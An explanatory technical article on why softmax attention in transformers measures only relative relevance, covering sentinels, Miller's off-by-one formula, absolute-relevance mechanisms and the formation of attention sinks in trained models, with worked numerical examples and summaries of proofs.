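# Why softmax attention measures only relative relevance, and what follows for ignoring irrelevant context

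## How an attention head decides what to read

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, uses attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. For each word, the network gives a weight to every word it has access to, then mixes information from those words in proportion to their weights. In the standard design, a function called softmax produces the weights, which always add up to one.

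Attention comes from machine translation. Neural translation systems of the early 2010s often compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and generated the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this vector was a bottleneck. Each time their model produced a word, it ran a "soft" search over the source sentence. It gave every source word some weight, with more for those that mattered to the next word of the translation, and took the weighted sum. The model still used a recurrent network, which processes a text one word after another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence, used only attention to connect positions, and called the resulting model the transformer.

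### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, but its meaning can depend on the words around it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where *it* means the chicken. If the last word were *wide*, *it* would mean the road, so a useful vector for *it* has to contain information about the other tokens.

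The transformer builds up such vectors in layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, and the feedforward part is a small network that processes each token separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the token's vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. Each token has its own residual stream, and only attention moves information from one token's stream to another's.

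Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. Irrelevant material added by one layer therefore becomes part of the input to later layers, whereas an update of zero leaves the stream unchanged.

### One head, step by step

An attention head is one unit of attention. It has its own learned matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another and that training adjusts. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream of token $i$ as the head receives it (in current models, after a step that rescales it to a standard size). From each token's vector the head computes three shorter ones:

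$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query $q_i$ represents what kind of context is relevant to token $i$. Other tokens' queries are compared with the key $k_i$, and the value $v_i$ is the information token $i$ passes on if they match. Bahdanau's translation model used the same vectors for both matching and mixing. With separate keys and values, a token can match on one property (being a noun, say) and pass on another (which noun it is).

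The head now compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ by taking their dot product: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The dot product can be any number, positive or negative. It grows as the two vectors line up more closely, and also as they get longer. Dividing it by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, gives the score, which much of the literature calls a logit:

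$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every score positive however low it was, and then divides each of these exponentials by the sum of all of them:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The sum runs over the tokens up to and including $i$, for a reason that comes below. Last, the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, passes the result through a fourth matrix $W_O$ that restores the full length of the residual stream, and adds it to the stream:

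$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i W_O$$

Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values into matrices and write the computation up to $o_i$ for all tokens at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) merges $W_V$ and $W_O$ into one matrix $W_{OV}$, so that token $j$ contributes $a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$. This form shows more clearly that the weight $a_{ij}$ sets only the size of token $j$'s contribution, while its content comes from $x_j W_{OV}$, which does not involve the query.

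Suppose a query is compared with three keys and the scores are 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39. Dividing by the sum gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 2 and 6, the head's output would be 7.87 + 0.21 + 0.64 = 8.72. The best match gets most of the weight, but the other two keys still get about a fifth between them, because a score of zero has an exponential of 1 and so does not exclude a token.

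Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the exponentials from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, typical dot products are then around 8 in size, and dividing by 8 brings them back to around 1. In the example, a score of 2 corresponds to a dot product of 16. If the head had used 16 as the score, the first key would have received all but about two ten-millionths of the weight. Softmax is almost flat in that region, so small changes to the scores hardly change the weights, and training gets almost no signal about which way to adjust the scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products did worse than another scoring method when keys were long.

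### The mask, the first token and parallel heads

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if a head could read that token. Models that generate text therefore use a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get a weight of exactly zero. The mask depends only on a token's position, not on its content.

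The first token's query can attend to only one key, its own, so the head gives that key a weight of one whatever the score. Every later token can also attend to the first token. Many models reserve this first position for a beginning-of-sequence token, which precedes every text and so carries no information about any particular one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which trained models gave a large share of their attention to the earliest tokens regardless of meaning.

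A layer runs several heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, each with queries, keys and values of 64 entries, on a residual stream of 512. Together, the eight heads take about as much computation as a single full-width head. They used several because a single head has only one set of weights per query, so it averages together information from different places. Eight heads can follow eight different relations; one might connect a pronoun to its noun while another connects a verb to its subject. Jurafsky and Martin describe such specialisation as the intuition behind the design.

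Vaswani and colleagues describe an attention layer as concatenating its heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head working independently, multiplying its output by its own $W_O$ and adding the product to the residual stream. No head can therefore switch off another in the same layer, and each head adds its output even when the context contains nothing useful to it.

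### Validation loss and perplexity

Researchers comparing attention designs usually report how well the resulting models predict text. At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. Training adjusts all the model's matrices to reduce the average loss. Validation loss is the same average on text kept out of training, so a model cannot do well on it by memorising.

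Perplexity expresses average loss on another scale. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, define it for a test text of $n$ tokens as the $n$-th root of one over the probability that the model gives the text. The root adjusts for the text's length. If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the probability of the whole text is 1/16, its inverse is 16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. The average loss on the same text is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. In general, perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales, and a fall of 0.01 in loss is a fall of about one per cent in perplexity.

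Perplexity depends on how many tokens a text contains, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. It is also an average over every token, and most tokens may be easy to guess from the few words before them. A change that helped a model find one fact in a long document could therefore leave its perplexity almost unchanged, so tests of retrieval and question answering are also needed.

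### Why the weights sum to one

Vaswani and colleagues justify the scaling factor but not the softmax, which Bahdanau's model had already used. Later writers have given reasons for using the softmax.

One advantage of softmax is that it is smooth. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) stresses that the whole operation is differentiable, meaning that a slight change in a query, key or value changes the output slightly and in a calculable way. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by nudging each learned number in the direction that lowers the loss, needs this property. Picking only the best-scoring key would not provide it, because the choice stays the same under small changes and then jumps. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, describe "hard" attention models that do select one input, by drawing it at random according to the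 weights. Work of that kind has used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, instead of plain gradient descent.

Normalising also limits the size of the output. Since the weights are never negative and sum to one, the output is a weighted average of the values and cannot be longer than the longest of them, whether the head mixes ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Without the division, a hundred keys with a score of zero would each contribute their full value, and the update to the residual stream could grow with the length of the text. Later layers could then receive inputs larger than any in training.

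Because the weights have a fixed total, the keys also compete, and one can gain weight only if others lose it. *Implementation of an Adaptive Transformer Accelerator for Accurate Outdoor Localization* (2026), a paper on transformer hardware, attributes this effect directly to the normalisation. Competition is useful for many purposes. For example, when the model processes *it* in the sentence about the chicken, a head that connects pronouns to nouns should concentrate on *chicken* and *road* rather than take in every earlier token at full strength.

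It is uncertain how far these reasons explain the success of softmax. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) states that nobody yet understands why this form of attention works so well in language models. Making tokens compete for weight also has a drawback. Galassi and colleagues observe that a softmax weight can be read as the probability that a token is the *most* relevant one. They contrast softmax with the sigmoid, which maps each score to a number between zero and one independently of the other scores. Its output can be read as the probability that the token is relevant. The softmax reading assumes that some token deserves the most weight. Bae and colleagues point out that a model whose weights must sum to one cannot lower all of them together, even when no token merits much attention.

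When nothing in its context is relevant to the query, a head should ideally leave the residual stream unchanged, but its attention weights must still sum to one. Such cases are common. For example, a head that connects pronouns to nouns also has to process every token that isn't a pronoun.

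## Why softmax weights cannot say that nothing is relevant

When an attention head that connects pronouns to nouns processes a comma, it may give every key a low score. Softmax then turns these low scores into weights that can look just like those of a successful match. This happens partly because the weights must sum to one, which is the explanation writers often give, but other properties of softmax also contribute. Some proposed replacements remove only one of these properties.

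### Softmax uses only the differences between scores

If every score rises by the same constant $c$, every exponential grows by the factor $e^c$, which cancels in the division:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_l e^{s_l + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_l e^{s_l}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

Mathematicians call this property shift invariance. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 gave weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Lowering each score by ten, to −8, −10 and −10, gives exactly the same weights. A negative score means the key points away from the query, so even the best key is now a poor match, but it still gets 79 per cent of the weight.

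For each query, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* subtracts the average score from every score. Both sets of scores in the example then become 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, and applying softmax to these centred scores gives the original weights. The average, which is 0.67 in one case and −9.33 in the other, therefore has no effect on the weights.

Other ways of normalising preserve some information about the level of the scores. *When Does Polynomial Attention Concentrate?* studies polynomial attention, which raises each score to a power instead of exponentiating it, then divides by the total. According to the paper, softmax is the only shift-invariant rule among those that apply one continuous, positive function to each score and divide by the sum. With squares, for example, scores of 2, 1 and 1 give weights of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, but adding 10 to each score changes the weights to 0.37,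 0.31 and 0.31. The level now affects how evenly the head spreads its weight, but the weights still sum to one, so removing shift invariance alone would not let a head reject everything.

### The weights have a fixed total

If four keys match a query equally badly, an attention head gives each a weight of 0.25. It gives them the same weights if they all match equally well. An observer therefore cannot judge the quality of a match from its weight without knowing something about the other keys.

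Softmax also gives every accessible key a positive weight, however low its score. A key that scores 13.8 below the best one gets a millionth of the best key's weight, and a key 20.7 below gets a billionth. Computers round very small numbers to zero, which happens at a gap of roughly 100 with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding can therefore remove individual keys, but never the best one, because its gap is zero.

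*Quantizable Transformers*, a paper on storing models' numbers at lower precision, examines heads that learn to leave the residual stream unchanged or to update only part of it. These heads need some attention weights to be exactly zero, but softmax can only approach zero as its inputs move further apart. Training therefore keeps pushing the inputs apart, and the paper links this to the extreme internal values that make models hard to compress.

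Adding a key lowers the weight of every other key. The new exponential enlarges the denominator, so each existing weight is multiplied by one minus the new key's weight. If a fourth key with a score of 0 joins keys with scores of 2, 0 and 0, it gets a weight of about 0.10, and the best key's weight falls from 0.79 to 0.71 although its match with the query has not changed. The loss depends on the new key's score. A key that scores 20 below the best key gets at most about two billionths of the weight, so it would take a great many such keys to make a difference. Irrelevant text therefore always dilutes attention a little, but we can only find out how much by measuring trained models.

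Because the weights always sum to 1, the head's output also doesn't reflect how much evidence there is. If every key and value in a text occurred twice, each weight would halve and the output would stay the same. *What Softmax Throws Away* (2026) calls this repetition invariance and proposes rescaling the output according to how widely the weights are spread. This can help a model tell one matching key from ten. But the correction depends only on the softmax weights, which are the same for the scores 2, 0, 0 as for −8, −10, −10, so it can't help the model tell a good match from a bad one.

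### The output is an average of the values

A head's output is a weighted average of the values, so it cannot leave their range. If the values are the numbers 10, 2 and 6, the output lies between 2 and 10 whatever the scores, so the head cannot output zero. For vectors, the possible averages fill a region called the convex hull. With three values in a plane, this region is the triangle with the values at its corners. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020) describes the region as a cage around the output.

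Richter and Wattenhofer also prove that no such average can compute the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose, for simplicity, that each input is a token whose value depends only on whether the input is 0 or 1. When both inputs are 0, the two values are identical, so any average of them is that same value. XOR is 0 here, so the value of a 0 must be 0. By the same reasoning, the value of a 1 must also be 0. A mixed pair then averages to 0, but XOR requires 1. They note that a model with several heads and layers can represent XOR, so the limit applies to a single averaging step.

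Richter and Wattenhofer conjectured that confining the output to the convex hull also makes models harder to train, and they replaced softmax with a normalisation that subtracts the average score, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are), multiplies by a learned number $g$ and adds a learned number $b$. Weights can now be negative, so the output can leave the convex hull. In one experiment, small models had to find the smallest, the first or the largest number in a sequence of 128, depending on which numbers the sequence contained. Richter and Wattenhofer tried eight model widths and ten learning rates, with five random starts for each combination. Every design learned the task well with some settings, so the restriction did not prevent the models from solving it, but the designs with softmax succeeded over a narrower range of settings. This supports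 the conjecture for small models on artificial tasks.

Their replacement still measures each key's relevance only relative to the other keys. Because it subtracts the average score, it is shift-invariant like softmax and gives the same weights for scores of 2, 0, 0 as for −8, −10, −10. The centred scores sum to zero, so the weights on $N$ keys always total $N \times b$. A head's output can therefore lie outside the convex hull even though its weights cannot show that every match is poor.

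### Earlier responses to a missing match

The problem of a missing match predates the transformer. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) describes a language model designed to reuse rare words from the recent text, such as the name of a person introduced two paragraphs earlier. A component called a pointer compared a query with the recurrent network's states at earlier words, and softmax turned the scores into probabilities for the next word. If a word occurred several times, its weights were added together. The pointer could only predict words that were already in the text it searched.

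Merity and colleagues therefore added an entry to the softmax that belonged to no word. They called it the sentinel, after a programming technique in which a special value at the end of a list stops a search that has found nothing. The sentinel has a learned vector, and its dot product with the query gives its score. Whatever weight $g$ it receives goes to an ordinary prediction over the whole vocabulary:

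$$p(w) = g\, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} a_i$$

Suppose the sentinel has a score of 0. If three earlier words score 2, 0 and 0, the sentinel gets about a tenth of the weight. If they score −8, −10 and −10, it gets 99.96 per cent. The two cases now differ because the words' scores all fall by 10 while the sentinel's stays at 0. The sentinel's score acts as a threshold for the words' scores, although it can change from one query to the next.

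Merity and colleagues made the sentinel compete directly with the words within the pointer's reach, rather than using the network's current state to decide whether to use the pointer. They argued that a state of fixed size could not reliably record which words were still within reach. They described the competition as crucial to their best model, which achieved a record perplexity of 70.9 on the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus.

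The sentinel served a model that had something useful to do with the leftover weight. An attention head with no match would ideally do nothing with it. Richter and Wattenhofer, who believed that they were the first to question softmax in self-attention explicitly, were mainly concerned with the shape of the convex hull. Evan Miller made the case for doing nothing in a 2023 essay, *Attention Is Off By One*. The programmer kyegomez (2023), in *Quiet Attention*, summarises it: softmax always gives out the same total weight, so a head cannot express "no preference". Miller proposed to add one to the denominator:

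$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to including a sentinel with a fixed score of 0 and a value of zero, since $e^0 = 1$. The scores 2, 0 and 0 then produce a total weight of 0.90, and −8, −10 and −10 produce 0.0004.

The code that kyegomez published with the summary accidentally undoes most of this. Like most softmax software, it first subtracts the largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer. This is harmless in ordinary softmax, which is shift-invariant. Miller's formula is not, so the code would also have to scale the added 1 by the same factor as the exponentials, but it leaves the 1 unchanged. The largest exponential is then always 1, so the total weight never falls below a half, and both example sets of scores give 0.56. A head using this code could not bring its total weight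 close to zero, as the formula was meant to allow.

### Absolute relevance

A softmax attention head has no measure of a key's relevance that is independent of the other keys. *Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) calls such a measure absolute relevance and proposes an attention mechanism, screening, that provides it by comparing each key with a threshold. The April 2026 version contrasts this with softmax, where a key gets a large weight only by outscoring other keys, not by exceeding a fixed threshold.

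The September version sets out explicit conditions. A mechanism is absolute across context lengths if it assesses each accessible key independently of the others, on a bounded scale that stays the same as the text gets longer. It must be able to reject a key completely, or all keys at once. Its weights must not have to sum to one, and users must not have to adjust it for texts of different lengths. Nakanishi splits this definition into seven properties:

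| Property | Condition | Does softmax have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Variable total mass | The weights need not sum to one | No |
| Pairwise independence | A key's weight does not depend on which other keys are present | No |
| Boundedness | Each weight has a finite upper limit | Yes |
| Exact rejection | An accessible key can get a weight of exactly zero because of its content | No |
| Empty selection | All accessible keys can get a weight of exactly zero at once | No |
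| No explicit length term | The formula for the weights does not contain the length of the text | Yes |
| No inference scaling | The model runs at every length without adjustment | Not in Nakanishi's main softmax baseline |

The causal mask, which ignores content, does not count as exact rejection.

A mechanism with empty selection must also have exact rejection and a variable total. Pairwise independence also requires a variable total. If the total were always one, a lone key would get a weight of one, and adding a second key with positive weight would reduce the first key's weight.

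The reverse implications do not hold. The weights in Miller's formula have a variable total that can approach zero but never reaches it when the scores are finite. Entmax, a relative of softmax, can give low-scoring keys a weight of exactly zero, but its weights sum to one, so they cannot all be zero. A sigmoid computes each key's weight independently, but its output is always positive.

Even tiny weights on irrelevant tokens can add up. If weights run from zero to one, 100,000 irrelevant tokens with weights of 0.0001 have a total weight of ten, which is ten times the weight of one fully relevant key. How much this distorts the output depends on the values. If the irrelevant values have a length of one and point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their weighted sum has a length of about 0.03. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of ten. Setting the irrelevant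 weights to exactly zero removes the problem in both cases, provided the threshold is in the right place.

The condition on scaling is less closely tied to relevance than the others, because whether a model meets it depends partly on the position encoding. Nakanishi's main softmax baseline adjusted how it represented positions in texts longer than those it had trained on. In the same comparison, softmax with a different position encoding needed no adjustment.

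Nakanishi cautions that a mechanism with all seven properties will not necessarily perform better. "Absolute" also refers only to the scale. A high weight on that scale means that a learned query and a learned key match well, but training may have produced queries that match the wrong keys.

### What a head and a network can express

All of this concerns the weights one head distributes over the tokens in its context. A transformer has several ways to keep the resulting output from doing harm, some of them within the head itself.

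The head can put its weight on a token whose value is close to zero. The weights still sum to one, but the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Values can also cancel. If two tokens have opposite values and equal weights, their average is zero. Even unrelated values partly cancel, and the average of 100 perpendicular values of length one has a length of 0.1. Richter and Wattenhofer point out that this happens at the start of training, when scores are close to zero and weights are nearly equal, so attention contributes less to a token's vector in longer texts. In a text of two tokens, the average would still have a length of 0.71, so a head cannot rely on this effect in short texts.

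Some models also have biases, which are learned vectors that a layer adds to its results whatever the input. Because the weights sum to one, a bias on the values passes into the head's output unchanged and can shift the convex hull of the values until it contains zero. If the head produces roughly the same output every time it finds no match, a bias added after the head can cancel that output. That bias still applies when the head does find a match, so the relevant values have to compensate for it.

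Another head in the same layer, or a later layer, can cancel an unwanted contribution by adding the opposite vector. But a later layer receives only the residual stream, not the attention scores, so it has to detect the contribution among everything else in the stream. This is easy if the head's output has a distinctive form when nothing is relevant, and harder if the output is an ordinary-looking average of the text's contents.

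*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of all preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero otherwise. The paper proves that softmax models need an attention sink for this task, meaning a position that attracts much of the weight whatever its content. Attention that replaces softmax with an unnormalised rectifier (a function that turns negative scores into zero) can do the task without a sink. The result concerns how a softmax model outputs zero, and does not imply that it cannot.

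Attention weights do not reliably show whether a head is doing anything. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies judged heads inactive from their weights alone, and that the number of heads counted as inactive depends on the definition. A head with sharply focused weights may add almost nothing if the values it reads are small, while a head with nearly equal weights may add a large vector if the values share a direction.

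The raw scores still contain the level that softmax discards, but they don't directly measure absolute relevance either. They have no upper or lower limit, and a score such as −8 or 2 has no fixed meaning. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* observes that a query with a large norm (a long vector) can produce high scores with all the keys, not only the relevant ones.

Training does not give the scale a fixed meaning either. Adding the same vector $u$ to every key in a trained model, just before a head compares the keys with the query $q_i$, changes every score for that query by the same amount, $q_i \cdot u / \sqrt{d_k}$, so the weights and the model's predictions stay the same. Two models can thus behave identically while their scores differ by ten or a hundred, and training, which adjusts a model according to its predictions, does not favor one over the other. A threshold of zero on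 the raw scores might accept a key in one model and reject the same key in the other.

A threshold needs a reference point that shifts with the scores. The sentinel is one, because adding $u$ to its vector too would leave every comparison unchanged. An ordinary token can also serve as the reference if its score stays steady while the others vary, as the first token's does in many trained models.

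## How trained models ignore their context anyway: the attention sink

When nothing in a text matches a head's query, its attention weight still has to go somewhere. In many trained language models, most of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues coined the term in 2023, but several groups had already described the pattern in 2019, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). The earlier names included "null attention" and "no-op", after the computer instruction that does nothing.

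### How a sink switches off a head

A token can serve as a sink if it has a high score and a short value vector. It receives most of the weight when the other keys match the query poorly, but it adds almost nothing to the residual stream because its value vector is short. When a relevant token outscores the sink, the head passes on that token's value.

The effect is easiest to calculate for an idealised sink, a reference key with a score of $b$ and a value of exactly zero. Let $s_j$ be the scores of the other keys, and $o$ the output that ordinary softmax would give for those keys alone. The reference key adds $e^b$ to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the new output is

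$$o' = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{e^b + \sum_l e^{s_l}} = \frac{\sum_l e^{s_l}}{e^b + \sum_l e^{s_l}}\; o$$

The fraction in front of $o$ is the total weight left for the other keys. Dividing its top and bottom by the sum of the exponentials turns it into a sigmoid:

$$o' = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logsumexp}(s) - b\big)\, o, \qquad \operatorname{logsumexp}(s) = \ln \sum_l e^{s_l}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

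Logsumexp is a smoothed maximum. It is never lower than the highest score and, for $N$ keys, exceeds it by at most $\ln N$. The head therefore behaves like ordinary softmax with its output multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which equals one half when the logsumexp equals $b$.

Miller's formula is the case $b = 0$. The scores 2, 0 and 0 have a logsumexp of 2.24, which gives the total weight of 0.90 found earlier. The scores −8, −10 and −10 have a logsumexp of −7.76, which gives a total weight of 0.0004. If the values are 10, 2 and 6, plain softmax outputs 8.72 for both sets of scores. With the reference key, the output is 7.88 for the good match and 0.004 for the poor one.

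A reference key restores information about the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, so the total weight on the other keys can vary. In a real model, $b$ is the query's score with the sink's key, so it can differ between queries. For example, the same head can give the other keys substantial weight when the query comes from a pronoun and almost none when it comes from a comma.

A real sink's value is also not exactly zero. If $g$ is the total weight on the other tokens and $v_s$ the sink's value, the output is $g\,o + (1-g)\,v_s$. When $g$ is small, the head outputs roughly $v_s$, so that vector has to be short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turn this into a bound. If the sink gets at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the weight, the output is no longer than $\delta$ and no value is longer than $V$, then

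$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

The other tokens share only $\epsilon$ of the weight, so together they can cancel a vector of length at most $\epsilon V$, where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector among them. For example, if a sink gets 95 per cent of the weight, $V = 1$ and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector has length at most $(0.1 + 0.05)/0.95 \approx 0.16$.

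With a reference score $b$, attention still lacks two of the properties missing from softmax. First, the keys still compete with one another. If $b = 0$ and the keys score 2, 0 and 0, the best key gets a weight of 0.71. Adding another key that scores 2 lowers that weight to 0.42, although the first key's score and $b$ have not changed. Second, no key's weight is ever exactly zero, so many poor matches can together get a large weight. If $b = 0$, one key that scores −8 gets a weight of about 0.0003, but 10,000 such keys together get 0.77. To keep their total weight small, $b$ would have to rise with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant tokens, or their scores would have to fall.

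### Sinks in trained models

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention weight, averaged over a text of 64 tokens. By this measure, 77 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL had a sink, as did 92 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 99 per cent in Llama 3 8B. On random tokens, the figure for Llama 3 was still 91 per cent, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means.

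The figure fell to zero in both Llama models when the text repeated one token throughout. These models represent the distances between tokens but not their absolute positions, so every token in such a text ends up with the same internal vector, and nothing distinguishes the first token from the rest.

The number of heads with sinks depends heavily on the threshold. Barbero and colleagues required an average weight of 0.8 and found sinks in 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 73 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version and 78 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter version.

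Sinks in these models have the two properties that a reference key needs. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026) found that GPT-2's scores for the first position reach far beyond the range of scores for all other positions. In Llama 3, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its key is also short, which by itself would lower the score, but the key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which more than compensates.

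Barbero and colleagues examined one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head concentrates its attention on that apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Among the tokens in their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token the shortest. The head therefore makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise, like an if-else statement.

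According to *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Tianyu Guo and colleagues described a head in Llama 2 7B that shows varied attention patterns on computer code but puts its weight on the first token when it processes Wikipedia articles. They called these states active and dormant. A count of sinks on ordinary prose would classify this head as dormant, even though it is active on code.

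These observations are correlations, but Gu and colleagues tested the reference-key account more directly. They trained small models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, in which every head had an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. In the standard model, 18 per cent of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, no head did, and 73 per cent had a sink on the extra key instead. Validation loss was practically the same, at 3.72 against 3.73.

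They then lengthened the extra key's fixed value. When the value had a length of 20 and pointed in one of the two directions they tried, only 1.5 per cent of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 26 per cent used the first token. The reference-key account predicts this, because weight on a long value would disturb the residual stream. Adding a learned bias to the values, without an extra key, left the sinks on the first token almost unchanged.

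Normalisation also affected how many heads had a sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential with a sigmoid but still divided by the sum, 30 per cent of heads had one, compared with 0.4 per cent without the division. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to an unnormalised sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 per cent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

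A model that relies on a sink must always be able to attend to it. To save memory, software can restrict attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, which eventually drops the first ones. Xiao and colleagues found that performance then collapsed, and that keeping the first few tokens alongside the window prevented this. Barbero and colleagues got a similar result with 120-million-parameter models trained with a beginning-of-sequence token always in first position. With the token present, 91 per cent of heads had a sink and the loss was 2.69. When they left it out at test time, the sinks disappeared and the loss rose to 7.56. Models trained without the token fixed in that position used whatever token came first as the sink, and performed no worse when the beginning-of-sequence token was missing.

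### A task that softmax cannot do without a sink

Gu's results show that small models form sinks when their attention weights have to sum to one, but training may merely favour sinks over other solutions. Yuval Ran-Milo proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax model can't solve one particular task without forming a sink.

Every text in this task starts with a beginning-of-sequence token. One later token, at a random position $j$, is the trigger. Each token is a vector of at least five numbers. The first three mark whether it is the beginning-of-sequence token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest are its content, which is random, except that the beginning-of-sequence token has none. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after the first, including the trigger itself:

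$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1} \sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

It must output zero at every other position. The task simplifies what the heads in Gemma and Llama 2 do, which is to collect information under one condition and output nothing otherwise. Ran-Milo measures a model by its worst error at any position in any possible text.

Theorem 1 applies to models with a single layer of softmax attention. For any small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if such a model's worst error is low enough, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the first token acts as a sink, receiving at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the weight at every position except the trigger.

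The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model with a tiny error gives ordinary tokens a noticeable share of the attention weight at positions where it should output zero. It seems the output could stay small only if the values of the ordinary tokens cancel or are all close to zero.

The tokens' values can't produce a zero output just by cancelling each other, because the output must be zero even in short texts. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value must be close to zero. If one ordinary token follows it, that token's value has nothing to cancel against, so its weight times its value must be tiny. With two ordinary tokens, the later one's contribution to its own output is still tiny, because adding a key to softmax never raises the weight of an existing key. The earlier one's contribution must then also be tiny for the total to be close to zero. Longer texts only lower these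 weights further. Each ordinary token's contribution is therefore close to zero by itself, and any token that gets a noticeable weight must have a value close to zero.

But a token's value is the same for every query. If the model sets the values of ordinary tokens to zero to ignore them elsewhere, averaging them at the trigger also gives zero.

The trigger's own value could still carry part of the answer. To show that this isn't enough, Ran-Milo takes two crushed tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in only one content number, and places each between the beginning-of-sequence token and the same trigger. The correct answers differ by half of $z - z'$. The model's answers are almost entirely scaled copies of the trigger's value, so both lie close to a single line. If there are at least two content numbers, Ran-Milo can always choose one to vary so that the difference points away from this line.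 The model's error then exceeds the permitted limit on at least one of the two texts.

Theorem 2 extends a weaker form of the result to several layers. For texts in which the trigger comes third or later, at least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions, again with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The theorem doesn't specify which layers or positions.

Theorem 3 shows that the task itself does not require a sink. Ran-Milo replaces softmax with a rectifier and divides each weight by the number of tokens after the first. The model can then be built so that scores are a positive constant when the query comes from the trigger and zero otherwise. It averages at the trigger, outputs exactly zero everywhere else and makes no errors, without giving the first token any weight. The division is there only because a rectifier sums values instead of averaging them, and the total weight can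 still be zero.

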